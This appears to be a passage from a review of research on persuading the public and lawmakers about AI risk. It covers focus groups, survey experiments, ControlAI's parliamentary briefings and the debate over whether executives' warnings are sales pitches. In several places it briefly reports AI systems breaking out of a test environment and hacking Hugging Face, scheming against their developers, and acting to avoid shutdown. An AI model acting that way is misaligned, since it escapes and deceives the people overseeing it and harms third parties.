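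A campaign with room for more than one sentence can discuss more than one kind of harm. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends starting with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, moving to a real incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, and only then discussing future catastrophes. In the University of Zurich experiments, headlines about extinction did not consistently make people less worried about present harms, so adding the later topics probably wouldn't reduce concern about the current problems.

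Trippenbach and colleagues also recommend aiming messages at two of the 20 groups identified in the Seismic Foundation's five-country survey. An algorithm grouped respondents by where they placed themselves between 15 pairs of opposing statements. "Tech-Positive Urbanites" use AI enthusiastically, take part in protests more than most people and worry about their own jobs. "World Guardians" are more affluent and slightly older, and 60% of them think there is too little regulation of AI. They take existential risk from AI more seriously when it adds to a danger they already know, such as war. Trippenbach and colleagues don't report how either group responded to the 18 messages, so it remains a guess that messages about concrete harms would work best on them.

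### Making a distant danger personal

Campaigners who want to talk about loss of control could also try to make it less abstract, for example by using personalised stories. Ashkinaze and colleagues tested such stories in an October 2026 study, but on the topics of science funding and satellite security, not AI risk.

Participants first answered questions about their circumstances. The AI system used the answers to write an opening scene, predict how the event would affect that person and outline a plot. Each participant then continued their story for six or seven minutes, and the system suggested a few more words whenever they paused. Participants accepted only 4,068 of the 23,496 suggestions.

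The table compares these participants with the two control groups, one of which wrote about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The differences are in standard deviations.

| Effect of writing a personalised story | Science funding | Satellite security |
|---|---|---|
| How close the risk felt, compared with an expert's story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| How close the risk felt, compared with unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
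| Policy support, compared with an expert's story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Policy support, compared with unrelated writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

In the satellite experiment, the measure of policy support included intentions, such as whether people would vote against a candidate who had cut funding for satellite security. The personalised story beat the expert's by 0.41 standard deviations on this part of the measure. Such intentions are closer to what campaigners want than a choice of the most compelling message, but Ashkinaze and colleagues asked about them immediately after the writing task and didn't check what people did later.

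The two risks felt about equally close after the writing, so something else must explain why policy support rose more for satellites. Ashkinaze and colleagues think people's views on science funding were more settled. Science funding had received about 30 times as much news coverage as satellite security in the previous two years, and political ideology explained more of the variation in people's answers about it (3.9% versus 0.7%). They didn't test this explanation directly. If it is right, personal stories about loss of control would work best while few people have firm opinions on it, and more people may soon form them now that AI is in the news so much.

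Making a danger personal can also distract people from the policy. This problem accounted for 12.8% of participants' substantive criticisms in the science experiment and 16.7% in the satellite experiment. Some participants had focused on their own predicament and lost sight of the wider issue, while others found that the story didn't explain how policy could have prevented the attack. The focus groups reacted similarly to job loss, thinking about retraining rather than legislation. A personal message about AI probably needs to show what a government could have done differently.

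Believability was a bigger problem. In the satellite experiment, 37% of the substantive criticisms were that the story was implausible, and one participant called it "a bit too doomsday to be believable". A story about human extinction would presumably provoke this reaction more often. A story about a smaller loss of control might be more believable, such as one about a day when a bank can't correct or switch off the AI system that handles its customers' payments. Researchers could randomly assign people to write that story, one about a chatbot that harms a child, or one about something unrelated, and then count how many in each group sign a petition.

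## Talks, articles and briefings measured without a control group

The randomised experiments included few lawmakers or people who go to evening lectures, because such people rarely sign up for online survey panels. Campaigners and researchers have instead warned them in person and recorded what changed, or run quick tests on small paid samples. Almost all of these campaigners and researchers wanted to spread the warning as well as measure its effect.

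### An hour at Harvard

At the Harvard book talk on 11 March 2026, Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on why sufficiently advanced AI could cause human extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at the university, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, followed by the audience for another 13. Kestin had collected counterarguments beforehand, such as that language models might be easier to align with human values because they learn from human writing. The audience heard objections, but Soares could answer each of them. That may matter, because AI Impacts found that readers' estimates fell when they saw unanswered counterarguments.

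Soares co-authored the study, so he was helping to measure the success of his own talk. The audience was close to what campaigners mean by smart non-specialists. Of the 89 people who answered both questionnaires, 45 had jobs outside academia, about half of them in scientific fields, and 13 were retired. Academics and non-academics responded similarly.

Attendees chose one of seven bands for the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment, from "under 5%" to "above 95%". Kestin and Soares used the midpoint of each band to calculate that the average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people chose a higher band, six chose a lower one and 54 did not change their answer. If the people who changed their answer had been equally likely to move up or down, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 8,500 times.

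The average is a better guide than the median to how much the evening changed people's answers. The abstract emphasizes the median, whose rise from 50% to 70% looks much larger. But because people answered in bands, the median can only move in whole bands, and a few people crossing the 60% line can move it by 20 points.

Those who knew the arguments least moved the most.

| How much they had heard before | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change (percentage points) |
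|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The top and bottom rows cover very few people. Nine newcomers each moving up one 20-point band would produce the whole 12-point rise, and two experts each moving down one band would produce the 4-point fall. The "experts" were also only people who said they knew the arguments about existential risk at expert level, and some may have learned those arguments from books like Soares's.

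All the groups started with similar estimates, but by the end, people who had known little about the subject tended to give higher estimates than people who had known a lot. The difference doesn't seem to be because the arguments had already persuaded the people who knew them, since those people should then have started with higher estimates than the newcomers. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts were better able to engage with the counterarguments. Another possibility is that a talk like this has a large effect at first, which fades as people read more or forget.

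The order of the questions may also have contributed. Attendees reported their earlier familiarity only after the event, when someone who had just changed their mind might decide they had known very little.

The share of people who were very or completely confident in their estimate also rose, from 17% to 28%, and confidence rose most among the newcomers. Kestin and Soares treat the link between higher estimates and higher confidence as a sign that people were updating their beliefs. The link is consistent with that, but an hour with a fluent speaker could produce it whether or not his arguments were good.

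### Early tests by advocates

The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to raise public awareness of threats to human survival, ran one of the first tests of this kind. Its *Paper Summary* (2023) describes how Alexia Georgiadis recruited 500 American and Dutch adults through Prolific, a website that pays research participants. Each group of 50 read an article or watched a video about the danger from AI, such as a CNN clip about Stephen Hawking's warning. Participants' average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

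Georgiadis also asked participants to list three events that could cause human extinction, both before and after they watched a video about AI. An average of 40% either added AI to the list or moved it up. This is a weak measure of persuasion, since people who have just watched a video about AI will have AI on their minds. Given that prompt, it may be more surprising that 60% did neither. The scoring also counted anyone who moved AI down the list as showing no effect, so random changes could only add to the total.

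Videos raised awareness by 4.8 percentage points more than articles did. Women responded 4.3 points more than men, and people with a bachelor's degree responded 3.0 points more than people with other levels of education. The education result is the least reliable. Georgiadis looked at age, gender, education, country and field of work, so one false positive would not be surprising. The comparison group also included people with higher degrees, so the finding doesn't mean that more education makes people easier to persuade.

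A commenter on the Existential Risk Observatory summary warned that Prolific's participants are unusually liberal and educated, and that 74% of them had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. Without weighting, the averages are more representative of Prolific users than of Americans in general.

In April 2023 Existential Risk Observatory tested seven more news items on 350 Americans, 50 per item. *AI X-risk in the News* reports the results.

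| News item | Added AI to the list or moved it up | Change in estimated chance of extinction (points) | Change in concern (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Economist | 52% | about +8 | +1.5 |
| CNN | 48% | +9 | +1.5 |
| CNBC | 48% | +9 | +1.3 |
| Time (Eliezer Yudkowsky) | 48% | +11 | +1.3 |
| Time (Barten and Yampolskiy) | between 30% and 48% | about +4 | +1.3 |
| Fox News, video | about 30% | about +8 | +0.7 |
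| Fox News, article | about 30% | about +4 | +0.9 |

The Observatory suggested that trusted outlets are more persuasive, because more than 80% of participants had some trust in the top four sources and fewer than two-thirds trusted Fox News. But the Fox News video raised estimates about as much as The Economist did, and no item raised them less than the second Time article. With 50 people per item, even the gap between 48% and 30% is only borderline statistically significant. The items also differed in content, so nobody can tell whether participants were responding to the outlet or to what it published. The article with the largest effect on estimates was by Yudkowsky, who co-wrote Soares's book, and it was far more alarming than what most newspapers would print.

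In *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson gave each of 100 Americans one of four short texts, then asked whether it had changed their concern about catastrophic risks. He did not ask about their views beforehand. Eighty participants came from Prolific and the other 20 were his friends and family. The survey took about three minutes on average. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned, and 81% said they were more supportive of federal regulation.

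The answer options make these figures hard to interpret. Participants could say they were less concerned, unchanged, or slightly, moderately or much more concerned, so someone who clicked at random would report increased concern 60% of the time. Wilson scored the answers from −1 to 3, so random clicking would average 1.0. His participants averaged 1.5.

A story about gradually losing control to AI scored highest of the four texts, at 1.88, and an explanation of how AI systems pursue goals too literally scored lowest, at 1.24. Each text had 25 readers, so the differences could easily be due to chance, as Wilson acknowledges. He called the study a pilot, meant to find out whether a larger one would be worthwhile. Few people said the texts had made them less concerned, which is some reason to run a larger study, but the pilot can't show how much the texts changed anyone's views.

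### Briefing lawmakers

ControlAI, which wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, has warned legislators directly about the risk of extinction. Its best-documented campaign is in the United Kingdom. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez (2025) reported that by mid-May 2025 she had briefed more than 70 members of the UK's four legislatures, and that one in three had publicly backed the campaign's statement. Her follow-up, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, reports that by February 2026 she had given 140 first briefings, 126 to parliamentarians and the rest to their staff, and that the statement had over 100 supporters. ControlAI (2026) put the success rate at about one in two.

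lgonza and a co-author, who compared the campaign with eight others, report that it had 125 signatories by May 2026. They declare a conflict of interest because they belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that some ControlAI staff founded and that collaborates with ControlAI. Their 48.5% success rate excludes anyone who signed by email or before a meeting began. Even if that rate applied to all of the roughly 160 meetings held by then, the meetings would account for only about 78 signatures, so more than a third must have come some other way.

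According to García Martínez, the first ten supporters were the hardest to win, and growth was steady up to 40 or 50. After that, supporters introduced their colleagues, and members found it easier to sign when they saw people they trusted on the list. Emails from constituents brought in perhaps five to ten more. A politician may sign because a respected colleague has signed, whether or not the argument convinced them, so a signature alone doesn't show that the argument was persuasive.

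García Martínez judged that 80% to 85% of the people she met had only a slight familiarity with AI, mostly from using chatbots for simple tasks. But they had all agreed to spend 45 minutes hearing about its dangers. ControlAI approached lawmakers of every party, and fewer than one in ten members of the four legislatures had attended a first briefing by February 2026. She noticed little difference between parties. A background in computing, an interest in environmental problems or a child working in technology seemed to matter more.

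#### What the signatures mean

Signing the statement is a weaker commitment than personally declaring that AI could kill everyone. An MP who thought extinction very unlikely could sign it honestly, because it begins by reporting only that Nobel Prize winners, scientists and chief executives have called the risk of extinction a global priority. It then praises specialised AI, describes superintelligence as a threat to national and global security, and calls on the government to keep its promise of binding regulation.

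Still, signing could hurt a parliamentarian politically, so it is better evidence than a questionnaire answer. García Martínez learned to discount politeness, since parliamentarians rarely tell a visitor that a meeting was a waste of time. She looked instead for signatures, introductions to colleagues and offers to host events. When ControlAI first showed the wording to staff and MPs, they predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". They were wrong, which is another reason to be wary of asking people which messages will work.

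Some supporters later took further action. The House of Lords held two debates on superintelligence in January 2026. In March a cross-party group of MPs proposed a power to shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. In September the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, and more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, wrote to the prime minister in support (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government said it did not support the ban. In November the Plaid Cymru MP Ben Lake was due to lead a debate that was the first of its kind, according to *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026). John McDonnell, a veteran Labour MP, signed ControlAI's statement, the March amendment and the September letter, so at least some of the support lasted for months.

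#### What the briefers think worked

García Martínez found that it helped to start with other people's authority, because when she said herself that AI poses an extinction risk, listeners asked how and she had to prove it. When she handed them the Center for AI Safety's statement, they read down the list of signatories, sometimes stopping at Bill Gates. Some parliamentarians replied that technology executives were hyping their products to attract investment, so she pointed them to Hinton's departure from Google and to employees who had been willing to give up millions of dollars in shares.

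She also cited experiments in which AI systems schemed against their developers, and compared AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, which have to pass safety checks before use. Personal experience of AI could make people harder to persuade. One staff member told her that ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes, "and not even very good ones". Faith in companies was another obstacle. One parliamentarian believed that a firm's board would stop any system that was too dangerous.

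One listener interrupted her to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" After that, she mentioned possible next steps much earlier. Witte's model predicts that this will help. Lawmakers are an unusually good audience for suggestions like these because they can propose an amendment or question a minister.

García Martínez learned this by giving the talk 140 times, and new campaigners have good reason to take it seriously. But her experience can't show which parts of the pitch mattered, because she kept revising it while the news and the list of supporters were also changing. The rise in her success rate from one in three to one in two could reflect a better pitch, a longer list of supporters, or the growing alarm about deepfakes that she mentions.

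Comparing ControlAI with other campaigns also doesn't settle whether its warnings about extinction persuaded people. It won about 94 supporters a year, similar to the 87 MPs that the People's Pledge won in a year for a referendum on EU membership, and about twice the rate of Zero Hour, a climate campaign. That is fast for an organisation that started with no contacts in Parliament and had about three people working on it. But the campaigns took place in different years and asked for different things, and some relied on constituents to apply pressure, so the comparison is better evidence about the effect of briefings than about the effect of mentioning extinction.

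ControlAI has since used the same approach in other countries. By March 2026 it had briefed 279 lawmakers across several countries, and it says it has briefed over 100 members of Congress and staff in the United States. These are counts of meetings, and a lawmaker can attend a briefing without agreeing with it.

### What could inflate the results

People who come to a talk or accept a briefing are probably easier to persuade than people who stay away, so the same message would persuade a general audience less. Dropouts can also inflate the measured effect. At Harvard, 40 of the 129 people who completed the first questionnaire did not complete the second. If none of those 40 had changed their minds, the average rise among all 129 would have been 4.4 points instead of 6.4. It would be smaller still if some had left because they disagreed.

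Demand effects are a problem mainly for the questionnaires, including the anonymous one at Harvard. Wilson's participants could easily tell what he hoped to hear, and 20 of them knew him. Parliamentarians face a different pressure. When two polite advocates ask them in person to sign a statement, they may find it easier to agree than to explain a refusal. But the possibility of having to defend the signature in public gives them a reason to refuse.

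None of the questionnaire studies contacted people again, so their results can overstate a message's lasting effect. Georgiadis cites earlier research in which such effects shrank by about half. At that rate, the Harvard rise would fall to about three points, though nobody has checked whether the effects of AI warnings fade faster or slower than those of other messages.

The lack of a comparison message matters most for the dispute over which warning to use. ControlAI's campaign shows that a warning about extinction doesn't necessarily put politicians off. But after 45 minutes with the same well-prepared visitor, perhaps half of the lawmakers would also have signed a statement on job losses or child safety.

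Lawmakers also hear about AI from many other people. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Min, 2026) describes a roundtable that members of a US congressional subcommittee held in April 2026. Their worries ranged from federal workers putting sensitive data into chatbots to existential danger. lgonza and the co-author concede that some of ControlAI's supporters might have reached the same position without a briefing. But British MPs hear often from technology companies, so ControlAI's audience had heard more than one side.

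A lecture organiser could fix several of these problems with little effort. Staff at the door would give the questionnaire to a randomly chosen half of the audience before the talk and to the other half afterwards. The half who answered first would serve as the control group, and because each person would answer only once, nobody could be influenced by an earlier answer. This design would be less precise than asking the same people twice. If individual estimates typically differ from the average by about 28 points, reliably detecting a rise of 6.4 points would take about 600 people, or several talks the size of the one at Harvard.

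### The gap with the randomised experiments

The effects in these studies look much larger than those in the randomised experiments, but part of the gap comes from how people report them. The average rise at Harvard was about 6% of the scale's length. Hoes and Gilardi found that extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 3% to 7% of the length of their scale. The questions were too different for a close comparison, but the averages give no reason to think that an hour with Soares had many times the effect of five headlines.

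Results also depend on how researchers ask about change. In the dissertation experiment, *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, the fearful article raised the share of people who gave existential risk the highest rating by seven percentage points. Wilson's texts covered similar topics, and 21% of his readers said they had become "much more concerned". The first figure compares two groups' views, while the second relies on people to notice and report a change in themselves. Wilson's readers could also choose from three answers that meant the text had worked, but only one that meant it had backfired.

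Differences in length and setting probably explain some of the remaining variation in results. A third of the Harvard audience raised their estimates and 7% lowered them, whereas the short written arguments in the AI Impacts test led to almost as many decreases as increases. A speaker with an hour has time to answer an objection that would otherwise lead listeners to dismiss the argument. The Observatory also found that longer articles tended to raise awareness more, but its articles differed in too many other ways to prove that length was the reason.

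But length can't explain why a single article or video raised estimates by nearly seven points in December 2022, about as much as a whole evening at Harvard did. The novelty of the message might explain it, since ChatGPT was a few weeks old and more than 90% of Georgiadis's participants had not named AI among the most likely causes of human extinction. At Harvard, too, the biggest changes were among people who knew little about the arguments. If novelty is the reason, the same talk will have less effect on audiences that have already heard the warning from the heads of AI companies.

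## Focus groups, trust and who delivers the warning

The research firm Engagious ran dial tests of scripts about AI risk with groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, participants turn a dial while they listen to show which parts of a script they like. The first round took place on 28 and 29 July 2026, and the second on 13 and 20 August.

Engagious wanted to start with problems people already worried about, use the credibility this earned to introduce catastrophic risks, and then call for regulation. In the first round, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run companies that build the technology, as the reason to take catastrophe seriously. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The conservatives' response is a little surprising, since Musk had campaigned for Donald Trump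 in 2024, but the script used the three names together, so participants may have been reacting to any one of them.

For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives with a real incident. While OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability in July 2026, the models got out of the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Booth (2026) writes in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that Hugging Face reported the attack to the police before it knew whose models were responsible, and that the immediate consequences were limited.

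Most participants had not heard the story before, and many were horrified. Groups in the first round had treated catastrophe as conjecture, but Engagious reports that the story had "a sizable persuasive effect" and that future dangers no longer seemed implausible, as the availability heuristic would predict.

The story may also have told them something they didn't know about AI. In its autumn 2025 survey, the Future of Life Institute found that just under half of American adults could accurately judge AI's ability to deceive people, and even fewer could accurately judge its ability to act to avoid being shut down. News coverage alone had evidently not filled this gap, since most people in the August groups still had to be told what had happened, even though OpenAI had disclosed its role on 21 July, a week before the first round.

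### What else changed between the rounds

Engagious changed several things at once, so the improvement can't be credited to the incident alone. The second script acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction and Hollywood. Participants responded by mentioning *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator* and episodes of *Star Trek*. Such films may have given people in these groups a familiar way to think about loss of control, although Trippenbach and colleagues worry that the films make it seem like fantasy.

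Engagious also dropped the claim that AI is making people dumber. People who used AI didn't think it was making *them* dumber, though they worried about its effects on children. The replacement claim, that AI is dehumanising, scored much better, especially with liberals. A more sympathetic opening could have made people readier to accept what came next.

The comparison also can't show whether the executives put conservatives off or simply added nothing. A script with both the executives and the incident might have worked just as well as the one Engagious used. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to hear the executives, the incident, both or neither.

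Engagious does not say how many people took part. Focus groups usually have about ten members, so each round probably involved a few dozen people, and one horrified participant can affect how the rest of a group talks. Engagious also doesn't say who paid for the work. Its summary reads as advice to people who want AI regulation, and without knowing the sponsor, it is hard to judge how much a client's aims shaped the scripts or which findings it reported.

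### An order of argument, and safeguards without fear

Engagious recommends the following order for both conservatives and liberals:

1. Current problems, such as jobs, data centres, harm to children, dehumanisation and loss of privacy.
2. Emerging problems, illustrated by the Hugging Face incident.
3. Future problems, starting with people who use AI to cause a catastrophe or to control others, and ending with AI that threatens humans by itself.
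4. Government action, which the script presents as necessary because the leading companies don't take safety seriously.

The script proposes six safeguards. The Department of Energy would test AI systems for risks, and companies would have to report worrying incidents and keep a "kill switch" for emergencies. The United States would tighten its export controls on AI chips, states could pass their own safety laws if Congress did nothing, and citizens would get more say over data centres. In the first round, participants supported all six whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

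The incident made catastrophe more believable, but that matters less because people already backed the policies this belief was supposed to promote. A campaign that wants only these six measures may not need to convince anyone that AI could end humanity. Belief might still matter if it makes people care more about the issue or hold their position when an opponent raises the cost, but Engagious reports no measure of either.

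Wording mattered more to conservatives. They accepted government regulation grudgingly and preferred specific measures to "more regulation", because they distrusted bureaucracy. Some liberals worried instead that companies would flout the rules or that officials would enforce them badly. One woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?" Conservatives were also more concerned about China, and some of the men feared that the United States would restrain itself while China did not. Most of those men supported a binding international agreement.

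Engagious also tested a script for the other side, which promised enormous gains in health, food production and the economy. Participants didn't believe many of these claims, or that AI would solve the problem of its own energy use or be an "infinitely patient tutor" for children. This is encouraging for campaigners, but a sceptic could instead reply that the companies exaggerate the danger for their own benefit. Engagious describes no script with this argument, which is probably more damaging than optimism to a warning that relies on executives.

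### How little people trust company leaders

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey published on 30 September, found that 24% of Americans had some or a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies, while 74% had little or none. Only 3% had a lot of trust, and 45% had none.

Distrust is so widespread that many liberals must share it, yet the liberals in the first round of dial tests found the three executives' warnings fairly convincing. If this result holds beyond a few focus groups, people can distrust someone and still believe his warning.

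Other surveys also rank company leaders among the least trusted. In Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026), Americans trusted independent scientists most to make decisions about AI, with 54% trusting them some or a lot, ahead of the general public (47%), state governments (41%) and Congress (36%). Only 13% trusted the chief executives of AI companies a lot, and 34% did not trust them at all.

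That 13% is well above Quinnipiac's 3%. Attitudes may have worsened between June and September, but the questions also differed, and small changes in wording can easily produce a gap of this size. The Washington AI Network survey found more trust in AI chief executives among the 18% of Americans who use AI several times a day. In that group, 44% trusted the executives, compared with 34% who trusted Congress. A warning from Altman might therefore be better received by frequent AI users than by other people.

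Americans' trust in businesses more generally to use AI responsibly has also fallen. Gallup (2026) found that 27% trusted them some or a lot, down from 31% in 2025 but still somewhat higher than in 2023 and 2024. The drop was especially large among adults under 30.

These questions are about whether companies and their leaders will behave well, not whether they tell the truth about danger. Someone who thinks Altman would put profit before safety may believe him more readily when he says that his product is dangerous. In the same Quinnipiac poll, 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, so at least 47% of Americans must have both had that concern and distrusted the people in charge.

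*Perceptions of AI* (Sanchis, 2026) comes closer to measuring credibility. It reports a survey of 6,300 people in 19 countries by CARMA, Sanchis's employer, which analyses media coverage for companies. Chief executives were among the least trusted sources of information on AI, and academics were the most trusted. But in the news coverage that CARMA analysed, chief executives made up almost half of the people commenting on AI. The chief executive category included the heads of many companies that don't develop AI.

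None of these questions was directly about whether executives mean what they say when they warn about extinction. Distrust of executives doesn't help the optimists much either. The Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* reports that voters agreed more with calls for careful stewardship of AI, or even with condemnation of it, than with expansive praise. The most popular positive statement was Altman's about AI speeding up scientific progress, but only 38% agreed with it and 18% disagreed. Researchers would have to show other voters the same words under someone else's name to learn anything about Altman as a messenger.

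### An experiment that changed the messenger

If people trust academics most, campaigners might expect a warning to work better from an academic, even though the expert-opinion argument did poorly in the AI Impacts survey. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) tested something similar on 2,142 Americans in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*. A control group read nothing, and the other participants read a short text about AI's environmental effects. The positive text said that AI could cut energy use and emissions, and the negative one described how much energy AI consumes. Each came from either a scientist or a journalist.

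Participants then answered questions on 200-point scales, such as one running from −100 (AI will affect the environment negatively) to 100 (positively). The table shows how much each text shifted their answers relative to the control group.

| Text and outcome | Scientist | Journalist |
|---|---|---|
| Positive text: belief that AI will help the environment | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| Negative text: belief that AI will help the environment | −28.4 | −30.4 |
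| Positive text: support for subsidising AI-controlled heating and cooling | +14.5 | +16.4 |
| Positive text: preference for an AI thermostat over a traditional one | +15.2 | +7.2 |

The content mattered much more than the messenger. Only one of the many outcomes differed significantly between the two sources. The positive text increased interest in AI-enabled fridges more when it came from a scientist, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

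This experiment is weaker evidence about AI executives than it might seem. The journalist was reporting scientists' findings, so both versions relied on scientific authority, and neither messenger was selling AI. It suggests that campaigners gain little by replacing one fairly neutral source with another, but it can't show what happens when they replace a chief executive with a scientist.

The experiment could also have missed a useful difference in policy support. The negative text raised support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies by 5.4 points overall and by 7.6 points when it came from a scientist, which implies a rise of only about 3 points when it came from a journalist. Chance could easily explain that gap, but with only about 430 people in each group, the experiment would miss a real gap that large about three times in four.

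Brodeur and colleagues also found that complaints about one harm can affect how people see AI in general. People who read the negative text about energy became 10.5 points more pessimistic about what AI will do to humanity, while their support for regulation rose by only about half as much. A campaign about data centres might therefore make people warier of AI as a whole without mentioning extinction.

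### Are the warnings a sales pitch?

People have suspected the executives' motives since at least the boom that followed ChatGPT. Fortune's *Most Americans see A.I. as an existential threat* (May 2023) included the complaint that such warnings support the industry's story that its product is so powerful it must be valuable.

The argument intensified again in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and on 12 September he published his essay calling for slower development. *The men building AI want us to fear it* (Samrat X and Sharma, 2026) describes how Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, then backed Amodei.

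The blogger Scott Alexander set out to rebut the cynics the following month. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, divides their charge into three versions:

- **Hype:** An AI that is clever enough to kill everyone must be clever enough to be useful in an office.
- **Distraction:** Newspaper space devoted to extinction is space that can't go to plagiarism or water use.
- **Regulatory capture:** If AI is dangerous, governments may allow only a few large, well-connected companies to build it.

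Michael Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, makes a moderate case for the first in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (2026). He accepts that the risks can be real, but points out that OpenAI and Anthropic both hope to sell shares to the public at valuations of around a trillion dollars, and that investors need to believe the technology is extraordinarily powerful. He argues that the warnings help sell AI whether or not the executives intend them to.

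Serazio's own research on advertising doesn't fit especially well with the idea that the threat of extinction sells chatbots. He studied more than 70 television commercials for AI and found themes that included efficiency and empowerment for entrepreneurs. Other adverts show AI organising a book club or writing a child's fan letter. If the threat of extinction sold chatbots, one might expect at least a hint of it in the adverts.

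The warnings could still appeal to investors. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) argues that talk of danger helps a few companies raise money, because it suggests that only they can build AI safely, but that it also frightens consumers. The March article cites an NBC News poll in which only 26% of voters viewed AI positively. The charge that the warnings are hype is therefore more plausible for fundraising than for selling subscriptions, but neither Axios nor Serazio shows that any investor paid more because of a warning.

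There is also little evidence that extinction warnings distract people from AI's present harms, at least among the public. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign that extinction headlines made people worry less about those harms. Their finding doesn't show what executives hoped to achieve with such warnings.

Alexander considers regulatory capture the most popular version. According to Fortune, Altman himself raised the danger of rules that favour big companies like his own when he visited Congress in 2023. He may have been sincere, or he may have wanted to disarm his critics. The rules that the companies lobby for would be more revealing. An expensive licence for every developer would protect large companies from small ones, but California's SB 53 places its main duties on the largest developers. An agreement among the leading companies to slow down is harder to classify, because it could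 reduce their sales but preserve their lead.

### What Alexander's reply establishes

Alexander thinks all of these stories are "clearly false". He argues first that experts outside the companies are just as worried as those inside. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, more than half put the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 10% or more, and 72% wanted safety research to get higher priority. Hinton and Bengio, who helped invent the technology, have devoted themselves to warning about it. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, runs an AI company worth $3 billion and says he isn't worried.

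Alexander adds that some former employees risked a lot of money to speak out. Kokotajlo refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares, and Coxon probably gave up millions when he left Anthropic.

This is good evidence that the companies didn't invent the fear. It is weaker evidence about why their executives repeat it, because a company can profit from publicising a danger that independent scientists also believe in. Alexander gives no matching survey figure for company staff, so he hasn't really shown that the two groups are equally worried.

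His second argument is more relevant to motive. In October 2013, Amodei had a long debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others about the risk that superintelligence could destroy humanity. OpenAI and Anthropic did not yet exist, and Amodei didn't work in technology. In a 2017 podcast, while working at OpenAI, he said he hoped that AI developers could cooperate on safety as more organisations joined the field. He also hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who suggested to OpenAI's executives that AI companies form a coalition and eventually work with an international body.

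Amodei's call for coordination in 2026 is therefore close to what he wanted nine years earlier. He is very unlikely to have made up his fears to sell shares in a company he hadn't yet founded. But people can hold a sincere belief for years and still choose a convenient moment to publicise it, so the record doesn't show why he spoke so loudly in September.

Cynics can also find some support in the same history. Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, did not understand how a coalition would help the company beat its competitors, and kept asking how it could raise more money and win. A chief executive may write a warning because he is frightened, while colleagues who deal with investors or lobby governments use it for other purposes.

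Alexander also argues that the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb". Public opinion gives this some support, because if companies have been trying to make people like AI by telling them it might kill them, they have not succeeded. But companies sometimes adopt bad strategies, and a message that alienates the public could still attract investors.

Alexander has a strong case against the claim that Amodei is pretending, and a weaker one against the claim that the warnings also benefit Amodei's company. Serazio mostly makes the second claim, which is hard to refute because it doesn't depend on anyone's intentions. For the same reason, it explains little. Almost anything an executive says about AI's power could count as a sales pitch, including a true and urgent warning. Samrat X and Sharma reach a similar conclusion, that the bosses may be trying to fool everyone and AI may also be dangerous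 enough to kill everyone.

### Sincere warnings that people don't believe

Most people will decide whether to believe Amodei based on what they assume about rich executives, rather than by reading a 62-page debate from 2013. Some British parliamentarians did this when they told García Martínez that technology bosses were hyping their products. An honest warning can therefore fail, and a cynical one could succeed, depending on whether the audience trusts the speaker.

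Campaigners could tell people about Amodei's early record, or quote someone like Coxon who lost money by speaking out. Either might help, but raising the question of motive could also make people suspicious when they hadn't been before. An experiment could test this by giving everyone the same warning from Amodei and adding the 2013 history for one group, the accusation of hype for another, and both for a third.

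A company's actions may also affect how people receive its warnings. Sanchis thinks Anthropic's safety messages only began to resonate in 2026, when the company clashed publicly with the US government over export controls and military uses of AI. But her evidence is mainly that Anthropic and Amodei became much more visible in the news, which doesn't show that people trusted the company more.

Listeners don't have to trust an AI executive to believe that the Hugging Face break-in happened, which may help explain why the story worked on conservatives. OpenAI had an obvious interest in how people saw the incident, and a determined cynic could treat even its admission as a boast about its models' capabilities. But Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it was the victim of an unusually automated attack, five days before OpenAI took responsibility. Listeners still have to decide whether the break-in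 makes a catastrophe more likely.

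## Polls before and after the warnings of September 2026

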